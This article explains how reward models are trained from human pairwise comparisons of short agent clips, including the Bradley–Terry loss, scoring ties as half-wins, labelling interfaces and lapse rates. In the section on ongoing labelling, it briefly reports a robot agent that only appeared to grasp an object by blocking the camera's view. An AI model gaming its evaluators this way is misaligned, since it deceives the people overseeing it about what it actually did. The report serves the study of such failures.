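# Pairwise Segment Preference Labels with Ties: How Human Comparisons of Short Clips Train Reward Models

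## Learning a reward from comparisons of short clips

A pairwise segment preference label records which of two short clips of an agent's behaviour a person judged better, or that the person judged them equally good. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, use these labels to train a reward model, a function that assigns a number to each moment of behaviour. The agent then practises until its behaviour scores highly. The method suits tasks that people can judge on sight but struggle to define.

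### Why compare behaviour at all

An agent is a program that acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives an observation, such as the joint angles of a simulated robot or the screen of a video game, and chooses an action. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy, now usually a neural network whose parameters change during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a number called a reward at every step, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring a larger total reward over time. The reward function, which produces these numbers, therefore defines the task. The reward function for chess fits in one line, giving plus one for a win and minus one for a loss.

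Nobody knows how to write a reward function for most household chores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors. A designer who settles for a rough approximation often gets an agent that scores well on it but does the wrong thing. An algorithm can instead copy a person's demonstrations or infer a reward from them, but this fails when no person can perform the behaviour, as with a many-jointed robot whose body is nothing like a human one. Even then, people can recognise good behaviour when they see it.

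OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team spent two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. The function multiplied the speed of the backward roll by a weighted mix of height, joint movement and backward slide. It worked, but they found the result much less elegant than the flip trained from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. This example illustrates the difference in effort but doesn't measure it, because the developers picked the task and judged the elegance themselves.

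Agents of this kind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to score directly. The reward model learns from a small number of human judgments and scores the rest of the experience.

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than absolute scores mainly because people gave comparisons far more consistently. They also tested how well each kind of data trains a reward model, using a program that knew the true reward in place of a person. On simulated robots, a reward model fitted to comparisons did much better than one fitted to the clips' true totals, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither was consistently better. The case for comparisons therefore depends more on their being easier for people than on any general advantage in training.

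### The training loop

A *segment*, or clip, is a short run of consecutive observations and actions, which a person sees as a second or two of video. A *query* is a pair of segments that a *teacher*, either a person or a program that imitates one, is asked to compare. The recorded answer is the label. A *binary label* identifies the better segment, and a *tie label* records that the teacher judged the two equally good.

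In the system that Christiano and colleagues built, three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. Software cuts pairs of segments out of the recorded behaviour and sends them to a person, who compares them.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, and the agent trains on the new version.

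The agent starts by acting at random, so the first clips show mostly flailing, and the person picks the one that looks closer to the goal. The team asked for labels most often early in training, and the rate fell by about half each time the agent's total steps of experience doubled. For the backflip, the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience while the person worked for one hour. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

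With 700 human labels per task, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Seven Atari games were harder, but with 5,500 human labels the agents learned substantially on most of them and matched the true-reward agents on a few. The team estimated that 5,000 labels took roughly five hours of labour, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

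Labelling has to continue during training because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, and a reward model fitted to clumsy early clips can be badly wrong about skilful later ones. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long volleys. Even with fresh labels, the teacher can judge only what the video shows. In another of the OpenAI experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object only appeared to do so, by placing its gripper between the object and the camera. The developers had to add thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

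Some later methods train the agent on recorded behaviour instead of having it act during training. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose queries from a fixed dataset, fitted a reward model to the answers and used that model to label the whole dataset with rewards before training a policy on it. They reported strong results from as few as ten queries on tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems.

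### From a label to a loss

Fitting the reward model needs a rule that connects rewards to answers. Write $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the number that the reward model gives to observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ at step $t$. For a segment $\sigma$ of $k$ steps, add these numbers up:

$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \hat r(o_t, a_t).$$

The reward gap between the first segment $\sigma^1$ and the second segment $\sigma^2$ is $\Delta = \hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a much older rule from the statistics of paired comparisons, then gives the probability that the teacher prefers the first segment, written $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$:

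$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\Delta)}.$$

The hats mark estimates. The probability is 0.5 when the gap is 0, 0.73 when it is 1, and 0.88 when it is 2, and it approaches 1 as the gap grows. The teacher can therefore make mistakes, most often when the gap is small. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

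Now let $y = 1$ if the teacher preferred the first segment and $y = 0$ if the second. The cross-entropy loss for that label is

$$L = -\,y \log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) - (1-y)\log\bigl(1-\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)\bigr),$$

with natural logarithms. Only one of the two terms is ever live, and it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the teacher actually chose. Adding these losses over all labels and making the total as small as possible is the same as finding the rewards under which the whole set of answers was most probable, provided that the teacher's answers are independent of one another.

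Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a total of 5 and the second a total of 3. Then $\Delta = 2$, and the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first clip is 0.88. If the teacher does prefer it, the loss is $-\log 0.88 = 0.13$. If the teacher prefers the second clip, the loss is $-\log 0.12 = 2.13$. The two losses differ by exactly 2, the reward gap, so the loss for a wrong prediction grows with the gap. At $\Delta = 0$, the loss is 0.69 whichever clip the teacher prefers.

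The slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\hat P - y$. If the teacher's answer agrees with the model's prediction, the slope is $-0.12$ and training widens the gap a little. If the answer contradicts the prediction, the slope is $+0.88$ and training narrows the gap about seven times as strongly. Because the total is a plain sum, every step in a clip receives the same push, so the reward model cannot learn from one label which moment made the teacher prefer the clip. It can learn this only from comparisons involving other clips that share some of those moments.

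Using a plain sum of rewards assumes that the teacher is indifferent to when things happen in the clip and to what comes after it ends. Most work in the field makes this assumption, as *SP3O* (2026) notes before proposing an alternative. The formula has outcomes only for "first" and "second", so ties need a separate rule. Christiano and colleagues split the label evenly between the two.

### What the labels leave undetermined

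If the two clips with totals of 5 and 3 each last four steps, adding 10 to the reward of every step raises the totals to 45 and 43. The gap is still 2, and the predicted probability is still 0.88. The same holds for every constant and every pair of equally long clips, so we can't learn from such labels, however many we collect, whether a typical step is worth $-10$, 0 or $+10$. If one clip had three steps and the other four, adding a constant would change the gap, so the labels would provide information about the constant.

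Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur, provided teachers answer by the Bradley–Terry rule and can compare fragments of any length. The proof relies on some unusual queries, such as comparing a single step with an empty fragment. This query in effect asks the teacher whether the step is better than nothing, which sets the reward's zero point. Comparisons between clips of equal length do not include this question, so they leave the zero point undetermined.

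The missing constant does not matter if every episode lasts the same number of steps, because it adds the same amount to every policy's total and leaves their order unchanged. It matters a great deal when behaviour can end an episode early. A walking robot that collects a positive reward at each step has a reason to stay upright, while one that collects a negative reward does best to fall over at once. The documentation of imitation, a software library for reward learning, warns that the sign of the reward alone can solve some standard test problems. In MountainCar the episode ends when the car reaches the hilltop, so any constant negative reward teaches the car to hurry there. In CartPole it ends when the pole drops, so any constant positive reward teaches balancing. A reward model can therefore look excellent on such problems after learning only the sign of the reward, or fail because its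 arbitrary constant has the wrong sign.

Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by removing early endings. In the robotics tasks, they replaced them with a penalty that the agent had to learn about, and in the Atari games, they withheld the signal that a life or an episode had ended. They also rescaled the predicted rewards to have zero mean and constant standard deviation. By default, the library does not allow training a reward model from comparisons when episode length varies.

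Comparisons can reveal the size of the gap between two clips' total rewards, though not an offset common to all clips, because teachers make mistakes. If they never did, comparisons would reveal only which clip had the larger total. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, if a teacher prefers the first clip 73% of the time, the gap is 1, and if 88% of the time, the gap is 2. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the precise form of the noise and on repeating each query endlessly. Real datasets are small and rarely repeat a pair, so the estimated gaps depend a good deal on the assumed form of human error.

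### Where the method came from

The statistics are about a century old. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess, which followed a closely related 1927 model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley (1982) explained in *Paired Comparisons* that his interest came from taste and smell tests, which have no natural measuring scale and in which tasters tire if they face many samples at once.

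One of Bradley's examples has 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. The fitted strengths were 0.52 for the best and 0.11 for the worst, which implies that the best should beat the worst 83% of the time. Tasters chose the best over the worst in 112 of 140 trials, or 80%. The data determine the strengths only up to a common multiplier, so Bradley made them sum to one. Multiplying all the strengths by a constant adds a constant to all their logarithms, so this is the same ambiguity as the free constant in the reward model. His basic likelihood did not allow ties.

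A food company can estimate a strength for each product because tasters try the same products repeatedly. Almost no clip of an agent's behaviour is compared often enough for that, so reward learning uses one function, shared by all clips, to compute a clip's strength from its steps.

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) used pairs of short runs, typically ten steps long, that began in the same state. An expert judged which run looked more like the desired behaviour. Earlier work by Riad Akrour and colleagues had asked experts to judge much longer runs. Wilson and colleagues assumed that the expert had a target policy in mind, and they did not learn a reward. They measured how far each run strayed from what that policy would have done, then converted the difference into a probability with the normal curve, as in Thurstone's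 model, rather than the logistic curve used in Bradley–Terry.

They tested the method on four small control problems, and it recovered the target in all of them. In Mountain Car, 50 carefully chosen queries did as well as more than 500 random ones, because random queries tended to pair runs that were hard to tell apart. On an acrobot, a two-link swinging robot, 25 random queries were enough. However, the expert was a program that answered according to the same model the learner assumed, so the results don't show how people would answer. The method also needed a simulator that could start from any chosen state.

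Christiano and colleagues also used short clips, but their clips generally began in different states, a neural network replaced the target policy, and contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm supplied most of the labels on the standard tasks. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's experiments on whole runs, with less than ten times the human effort.

Later work has built on their method. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) traces two examples back to it: PEBBLE, which needs fewer labels because it re-scores stored experience whenever the reward model changes, and B-Pref, a benchmark that replaces people with deliberately flawed simulated teachers. *PrefO2O* (2026), which studies robots that first learn from stored data and then adapt online, still uses the summed reward, the Bradley–Terry probability and the cross-entropy loss. Its labels are 1 if the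 annotator preferred the first segment, 0 if they preferred the second, and −1 if they were indifferent.

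## What the teacher sees and may answer

Christiano and colleagues collected their labels through a web page that showed contractors one pair of short videos after another. Robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, which is 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. Atari clips lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer.

Each pair allowed four answers, one on each arrow key.

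| Answer | Key | When to give it | What the team stored | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left clip | left | Better things happen in the left clip | All the weight on the left clip | Raises its total relative to the other's |
| Right clip | right | Better things happen in the right clip | All the weight on the right clip | Raises its total relative to the other's |
| Tie | up | The clips look about the same | Half the weight on each clip | Pulls the two totals together |
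| "Can't tell" | down | The clip makes no sense or is hard to evaluate | Nothing | None |

The 700 answers for each simulated robot take 35 to 58 minutes at three to five seconds each. The longest jobs took about five hours, or about 3.3 seconds for each of the 5,500 answers for an Atari game. In the games, the first 500 labels covered an agent that was still acting at random. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels to give recent behaviour enough weight, so by the end of a full run the first 2,500 no longer had any direct influence. Team members labelled the new behaviours themselves, using 800 comparisons to train a robot to move forward on one leg and about 1,300 to train a racing car to keep level with the traffic.

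The standard rewards for the robots penalise large torques, meaning strong twisting forces at the joints, which a viewer cannot see. The team removed this penalty because it could not reflect preferences that people formed by watching the clips. The Atari screens showed the score, which a reward model could simply have read, so the team blacked it out, along with the speedometer in the racing game Enduro.

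### What the team told contractors

Contractors got a one- or two-sentence description of each task. For every task, they were told to pick the clip in which better things happened and to judge only events they saw in the clips.

The team defined "better" for each robot. The centre of Hopper, a one-legged robot, should move to the right, and moving left is worse than not moving. If two Hoppers roughly tie on this, the one with the higher centre wins. The same two rules apply to Walker, which has two legs. Ant, a four-legged robot, should above all stand upright or, failing that, hold its centre as high as possible. If both Ants or neither are upright, the one moving faster to the right wins. Swimmer and Cheetah only have to move right as fast as possible.

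These rules affect how many ties the dataset contains. Two Hoppers that travel equally far still get a binary label if one is higher off the ground, but two equally fast Swimmers get a tie because contractors had no second criterion for them. Whether a pair is labelled a tie therefore depends on the rules as well as the clips, and a team that adds another tie-breaker will collect fewer ties from the same videos.

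Contractors labelling Pendulum, in which a moving cart balances a pole, were told to expect many ties, because in many pairs both poles have already fallen. They were also told to expect many "can't tell" answers, because the pole is often off the side of the screen. A visible pole that has not fallen beats one that the viewer can't see, so contractors could still compare some pairs in which one pole was hidden.

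Two more rules concern how to weigh one part of a clip against another. For Reacher, a robot arm that should keep its tip near a red dot, being near for a while and then far away is worse than staying at a medium distance throughout. The team gave a similar rule for a double pendulum. Contractors who followed these rules combined the parts of a clip in a way the team had chosen.

Before judging clips from an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes, because it is often hard to work out from short clips what a game is about without having played it. They then got a list of good and bad events. In BeamRider, for example, shooting enemy ships is good and being shot is very bad. The team did not say how many ships make up for being shot. It told contractors to treat a clip as average play if the agent was already dead when the clip began, and as definitely bad if they saw the agent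 die. It also asked them to keep "can't tell" for when they were truly confused.

Instructions like these can improve on the true reward. On Ant, human labels trained a better agent than labels computed from that reward, apparently because people had been asked to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

Researchers now write similar rules for programs that label clips. In *MAPL* (2026), a language model compares 20 pairs of walking-robot trajectories at a time. Its prompt gives three times as much weight to matching the commanded forward speed as to matching the commanded turning speed. The model may consider the robot's gait only when both speeds are very close to the commands. It can label a pair as equally preferable, but it has no option for "can't tell".

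### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip and significantly less helpful per frame. Each answer applies equally to every step in a clip, so a longer clip gives the reward model more behaviour to learn from but less information about any single step.

The team chose clips of one to two seconds based on how long labellers took to answer. With very short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation, so trimming the clip further saved little time. Beyond a certain length, answering time grew roughly linearly with clip length. The team tried to choose the shortest clip in that linear range.

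Reward models trained on comparisons of single frames did much worse than those trained on clips, and would have needed significantly more comparisons to match them. This was tested only on the robots, because the Atari reward model takes four consecutive frames as input. Short clips gave more information than single moments, and people compared them nearly as fast.

Clips also produce fewer ties than frames would. In games where points are rare, two samples often both contain no points, and a simulated teacher that knows the true reward must then report a tie. The team noted that such ties never made up a large majority of their data, because a clip is more likely than a frame to include an event that distinguishes the two samples.

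One-and-a-half-second clips may be too short for some tasks. In the game Qbert, agents trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level. The team suspected that short clips of the game were confusing and hard to evaluate, but didn't test longer ones.

Some recent systems, such as *RL-VLM-F* (2024), compare single images using a vision-language model, a program that takes images and text and replies in text. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) builds on *RL-VLM-F* and treats each image as a segment of length one. Its tasks have a definite goal, such as opening a drawer. A single image can show how far open the drawer is but not whether it is moving, so the same approach would work poorly for a rule such as "move right as fast as possible".

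### Clips that start in different situations

When both runs start from the same state, as they did for Wilson and colleagues, any difference between them comes from how the agent behaved. The clips in the 2017 system generally start in different states, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Suppose one clip begins with Hopper in mid-leap and the other with Hopper lying on the ground. In the first clip, Hopper moves further right even if it does nothing skilful. In the second, it may recover impressively but end up barely ahead of where it began. Which clip a person chooses would depend on whether they want to reward skill or distance.

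Christiano and colleagues told contractors judging a game to ignore how the agent got into its situation, even if one agent had more lives or had reached a later level. This fits a reward model that adds up what happens inside the clip, but people have to set aside something they naturally notice. They may also look ahead, and *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models people as adding the value of the state where a clip ends to the rewards within it. Christiano's team acknowledged that different starting states make the comparisons harder to interpret, and cited their trained agents as evidence that the method works despite this.

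### A tie is not a "can't tell"

A tie and a "can't tell" both leave the teacher without a winner, but they mean different things. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), a study of university admissions, describes indifference (a tie) as information and incomparability (a "can't tell") as a lack of it. If clip A ties with clip C, and C beats clip D, then A should also beat D. If the teacher could not compare A with C, nothing follows about A and D.

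Discarding a real tie wastes a label, but recording "can't tell" as a tie is worse because it adds a false label. If a contractor can't follow two Qbert clips and the answer is recorded as a tie, the reward model is trained to give the clips equal totals, even though they may be far apart in quality.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, kept the two apart in their notation. A tie gets the label (0.5, 0.5), and the teacher discards an incomparable pair. Their simulated teachers, which know the true reward, follow a fixed sequence:

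1. If even the better clip has a true total below a "skip" threshold, discard the pair.
2. Otherwise, if the two totals differ by less than an "equal" threshold, record a tie.
3. Otherwise, choose a clip with the Bradley–Terry probability, and flip the answer with a small fixed chance.

The first step differs from what "can't tell" meant in 2017. The simulated teacher understands both clips but skips them because neither shows the desired behaviour. Christiano's contractors would call two fallen pendulums a tie, which would add a half-half label to the data. A teacher with a high enough skip threshold would leave the same pair out. When Lee and colleagues discuss their results, they describe this teacher as skipping queries with similar behaviours, which is a different rule from the one in their algorithm.

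*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a method for choosing clips that are easy to tell apart, defines the label (0.5, 0.5) as "incomparable". Its loss nevertheless treats the label as a tie, multiplying the logarithm of each clip's predicted probability of being preferred by 0.5. A person who gave this label whenever they could not compare two clips would therefore train the reward model to treat the clips as equal. The definition probably did little harm in the simulated experiments, where a script always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

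Other researchers write the missing preference as −1. *RL-VLM-F* uses this label when the vision-language model sees no discernible difference between two images, and leaves such pairs out of training. In *PrefO2O*, −1 stands for indifference. The reward loss has one term for pairs labelled 1 and another for pairs labelled 0, so a pair labelled −1 adds nothing to it. Both systems thus treat ties the way Christiano and colleagues treated only "can't tell" answers. Ties can still affect the reward model in *PrefO2O* indirectly, because a second classifier trained on the same labels helps shape the representation that the reward model uses.

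Müller and Kudenko use −1 for "no preference", which could cover either kind of answer. Their cross-entropy loss also has terms for only two labels, so these pairs drop out. They tried a second loss as well, the mean absolute error, which copes better with noisy labels in some settings but did not improve their results. Here the code matters. Write $P_1$ for the predicted probability that the second image is better, and let $y$ be 0 if the teacher preferred the first image and 1 if the second. Without a leading minus sign that looks like a misprint, their formula is

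$$L = \tfrac12\Bigl(\bigl|\,|y-1| - (1-P_1)\bigr| + |y-P_1|\Bigr).$$

This loss correctly equals $P_1$ when $y=0$ and $1-P_1$ when $y=1$. When $y=-1$ it equals $1+P_1$, which has the same slope as the loss for $y=0$, so a "no preference" label would train the model as if the person had chosen the first image. The loss works only if the code removes such pairs beforehand.

The ordinary cross-entropy loss has the same weakness. With $y$ coded this way, its slope with respect to the second image's total minus the first's is $P_1 - y$. At $y=-1$ this is $P_1 + 1$, which is positive whatever the totals are, so training would keep pushing the second image's total further below the first's. The 2 that *MAPL* uses for equally preferable trajectories would cause the reverse problem if it entered the loss unchanged. To learn how a system handles ties, a reader therefore has to check the loss and any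 filtering before it, not only the label's definition.

### Interfaces built to help the labeller

The plain two-video page is quick, but it leaves people to work out for themselves what to look for. For *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) first asked twelve people to label 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin. Their page followed the design of Christiano and colleagues. In interviews, the participants said they had trouble settling on criteria, missed details and got bored. One treated knocking a can over as a serious fault until he saw the robot push a can down and then grab it.

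The team then built a labelling page that measures eleven features of each video, such as collisions, path length and how smoothly the arm moves. Buttons take the viewer to important moments, such as a collision or the robot letting go of the can. A chart shows how a video's most unusual feature compares with the rest of the dataset. The system starts with pairs that differ clearly, so that people can form their criteria early. It also regularly repeats an old pair to check whether the answer has changed. The page shows an encouraging message to consistent labellers and suggests a rest to inconsistent ones.

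The team tested this page by giving it to 21 people and giving another 21 a plain page with two videos and a progress bar. Each person labelled 105 different pairs plus ten repeats.

| Measure | Plain page | FARPLS | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs answered the same way | 79% | 89% | Yes |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s | Yes |
| Mental effort, from 1 to 7 | 3.28 | 3.00 | No |
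| Confidence in own labels, from 1 to 7 | 4.81 | 5.29 | No |

People using the new page gave about one more consistent answer in every ten repeats, but took 39% more time. Those using the plain page were about as confident, despite being less consistent. The team changed several features at once, so we can't tell from the study which one helped.

It also doesn't show that the labels were better for training, because the team trained no reward model on them and people can be consistently wrong. The FARPLS page may also have changed what people valued. Of the 21 people with the plain page, 18 ignored power usage and 14 ignored contact force, neither of which they could see in the videos. The FARPLS group had both measured for them. The videos ran up to eight seconds, much longer than the usual clips, and each answer took around 12 seconds on the plain page and 16 on the FARPLS page. The results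 might not carry over to pairs that people judge in three to five seconds.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface designed to get more labels from each decision. It arranges the agent's recent clips in a tree, grouped by similar behaviour, which the user explores through a circular chart. The user picks two groups of clips and says which is better. From groups of five and three clips, the software generates five labelled pairs, enough for every clip to appear at least once. The team first tried generating all fifteen possible pairs, but the resulting agents often got stuck at mediocre behaviour.

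Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning used both this interface and the standard one, for 21 minutes each, to train Hopper. They followed the 2017 instruction, including the tie-breaker on height. They produced 86.7% more labels with groups than with single pairs in the same time, and 10.8% of the group labels disagreed with the true reward, compared with 12.8% of the single-pair labels. Agents trained with groups scored 1,043 on average, compared with 648 for single pairs, but with ten participants the team could not claim statistical significance.

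The 86.7% overstates the gain in human judgement, because one decision about two groups produces several labels, and a mistake in that decision affects all of them. The usual loss treats these labels as independent. When the team held the number of labels equal in a separate simulation, their interface no longer had a statistically significant advantage over pairs. Participants also found the interface harder to use. One of the most successful participants called the standard page quicker and less mentally demanding.

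How a scene is displayed may also affect the answers. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), a study of robot navigation, each participant answered the same 25 queries in virtual reality and in two flat-screen views, so the researchers can look for answers that change with the display.

Some interfaces steer the answer more directly. In the human study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers chose a clip with the left or right arrow key and could press the space bar for "equal", but the researchers asked them to avoid it. The page displayed each clip's true total reward to help with pairs they couldn't decide. For those pairs, the label may come from the number instead of the volunteer's own view of the behaviour. Ties are scarce in such a dataset as much because of the request as because of the clips. The true reward can be displayed only on test tasks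 where somebody has already written the reward.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people were taught to work out a "score so far" for each clip. They practised on pairs, learning after each answer whether it was correct, and then answered which path had the highest score so far. This required them to calculate a sum, whereas contractors in 2017 had to pick the clip in which better things happened and could draw on anything they saw in it.

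## Scoring a tie as half a win for each clip

When a contractor reported a tie, Christiano and colleagues gave each clip half the weight. This needs no new loss function because the cross-entropy formula multiplies one logarithm by $y$ and the other by $1-y$, so $y$ can be a fraction as well as 0 or 1.

### The loss for a tie

Setting $y = 0.5$ makes both terms count:

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac12\log\hat P - \tfrac12\log(1-\hat P) = \tfrac12\log\bigl[(1+e^{-\Delta})(1+e^{\Delta})\bigr].$$

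The product in the square brackets multiplies out to $2 + e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta}$, which is the square of $e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}$. The square cancels the half in front, so

$$L_{\text{tie}} = \log\bigl(e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}\bigr) = \log\bigl(2\cosh(\Delta/2)\bigr),$$

where cosh, the hyperbolic cosine, is the average of $e^x$ and $e^{-x}$. The slope with respect to $\Delta$ is $\hat P - \tfrac12$, which is the general slope $\hat P - y$ with $y$ set to one half.

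| Reward gap Δ | Predicted probability for the first clip | Loss if the teacher prefers the first | Loss if the teacher prefers the second | Loss for a tie | Slope of the tie loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 2.02 | 0.48 |
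| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

If the teacher calls the earlier two clips, with totals of 5 and 3, a tie, the gap is 2 and the loss is 1.13. This is the average of 0.13, the loss for a preference that agrees with the reward model, and 2.13, the loss for one that contradicts it. The slope of 0.38 is also the average of the two slopes, $-0.12$ and $+0.88$. Training therefore lowers the reward of every step in the first clip and raises the reward of every step in the second, a little under half as strongly as if the teacher had preferred the second clip.

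When the gap $\Delta$ between the two clips' predicted rewards is near zero, the loss rises above its minimum by only about $\Delta^2/8$. When the gap is large, the loss grows almost linearly, by half a unit for each unit of gap. A tie label therefore has little effect on clips that the reward model already rates as nearly equal, and the size of its gradient with respect to the gap never exceeds 0.5, even for clips rated far apart.

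A tie is also the only label whose loss is lowest at a finite gap, which is zero. When one clip is preferred, the loss keeps pushing the two clips apart, because its slope is still $-0.12$ at a gap of 2 and reaches zero only at infinity. Other labels, or a penalty on large network weights, have to stop the gap from growing. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) overstates the case when it describes the binary loss as no longer pushing the clips apart once the preferred one leads.

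Even when a reward model predicts a tie perfectly, its loss on that label is 0.69. This matters when loss is used to measure fit. Christiano and colleagues held out part of the data and adjusted their penalty on large weights to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio would suggest that the reward model was memorising its training labels. Suppose the average loss on binary labels is 0.20 in training and 0.30 on held-out data, a ratio of 1.5. If 40% of the labels in both sets are ties, and the reward model predicts all of them perfectly, the averages become 0.40 and 0.46. The ratio falls to 1.15, although the reward model has memorised just as much.

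### A coin toss without the noise

In expectation, a half-half label trains the reward model identically to breaking each tie with a fair coin toss and storing the result as a binary label. With the coin toss, the loss is $-\log\hat P$ half the time and $-\log(1-\hat P)$ the other half. The average of the two is the tie loss, and the slopes average in the same way.

Scoring a tie as half a win for each clip adds less noise than awarding the win by coin flip. If the reward model already rates two tied clips as equal, the half-half label leaves their ratings alone, while a coin flip pushes them apart with a slope of $-0.5$ or $+0.5$. At any other rating gap, the coin flip's slope also differs from the half-half slope by exactly 0.5 in one direction or the other. Over 100 ties these errors partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 5 in the summed slope, as much as ten untied labels pushing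 the wrong way at a gap of zero. Datasets of a few hundred to a few thousand labels are too small for this noise to average out completely.

If a tie is broken by a coin toss and the result is stored, a neural network trains on the same arbitrary winner on every pass through the data. It can learn to reproduce that result from some accidental difference between the clips, such as the angle of a leg. A fresh toss on each pass would avoid most of this, but the half-half label gives the average of the tosses directly.

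Even a teacher that never reports ties needs a rule for them. Lee and colleagues define a perfectly rational teacher that prefers the first clip if its true total reward is higher and otherwise prefers the second, so the second clip wins every exact tie. If the software shows the clips in random order, each clip is equally likely to win a tie. The rule probably had little effect in their experiments, because their tasks give a finely graded reward at every step and two totals rarely match exactly.

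### Allowing for careless answers

Christiano and colleagues did not feed the Bradley–Terry probability straight into the loss. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, whatever the clips show. This fixed chance is a lapse rate. A random answer picks the first clip half the time, so the prediction becomes

$$\hat P_{\text{lapse}} = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05 + 0.9\,\hat P.$$

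The new prediction always lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so the loss for one binary label is at most $-\log 0.05$, or about 3.0. Without the lapse rate, the loss has no upper limit. If the human prefers a clip that the reward model rates 10 points lower, for example, the loss is about 10.

The team added the lapse rate because people make some mistakes even when the answer is obvious. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for these mistakes, because its predicted error rate falls towards zero as the gap between the clips' ratings grows. When the reward model rates two clips 6 apart, the slope of the loss is 403 times as steep for a wrong answer as for a right one, so one mistake cancels 403 correct answers, compared with 18 when the lapse rate is included.

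Without the lapse rate, occasional mistakes in the labels limit how far apart the reward model can place any two clips. If people choose the worse clip in 5% of obvious pairs, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry probability for those pairs is 0.95, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.9. With the lapse rate accounting for those mistakes, larger gaps can also fit the data.

Adjusting the prediction also changes how strongly a tie pulls the two clips' predicted rewards together. The tie loss is still the average of the two binary losses, but both now use the adjusted prediction.

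| Reward gap Δ | Loss for a contradicting preference, plain | The same with the lapse rate | Tie loss, plain | Tie loss with the lapse rate | Tie slope, plain | Tie slope with the lapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 1.13 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 4.02 | 2.72 | 2.02 | 1.39 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 2.95 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Without the lapse rate, the gradient from a tie grows with the gap between the clips' predicted rewards and levels off at 0.5. With the lapse rate, the gradient is largest at a gap of about 2 and then falls almost to zero. So when the reward model rates two clips far apart, a tie between them counts as a probable labeling mistake and has little effect on training. This is sensible if the reward model is right, but if it is wrong, neither a tie nor a contradicting preference does much to correct it.

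The adjustment was designed for two answers, but contractors had four keys. It accounts for someone who picks a clip at random, but not for someone who presses the tie key by accident or calls two clips equal after looking away. Simulated teachers also omit mistakes involving ties. Lee and colleagues' mistaken teacher flips 10% of its preferences, so it is wrong on obvious pairs twice as often as the 2017 lapse rate implies, but it never turns a preference into a tie or a tie into a preference.

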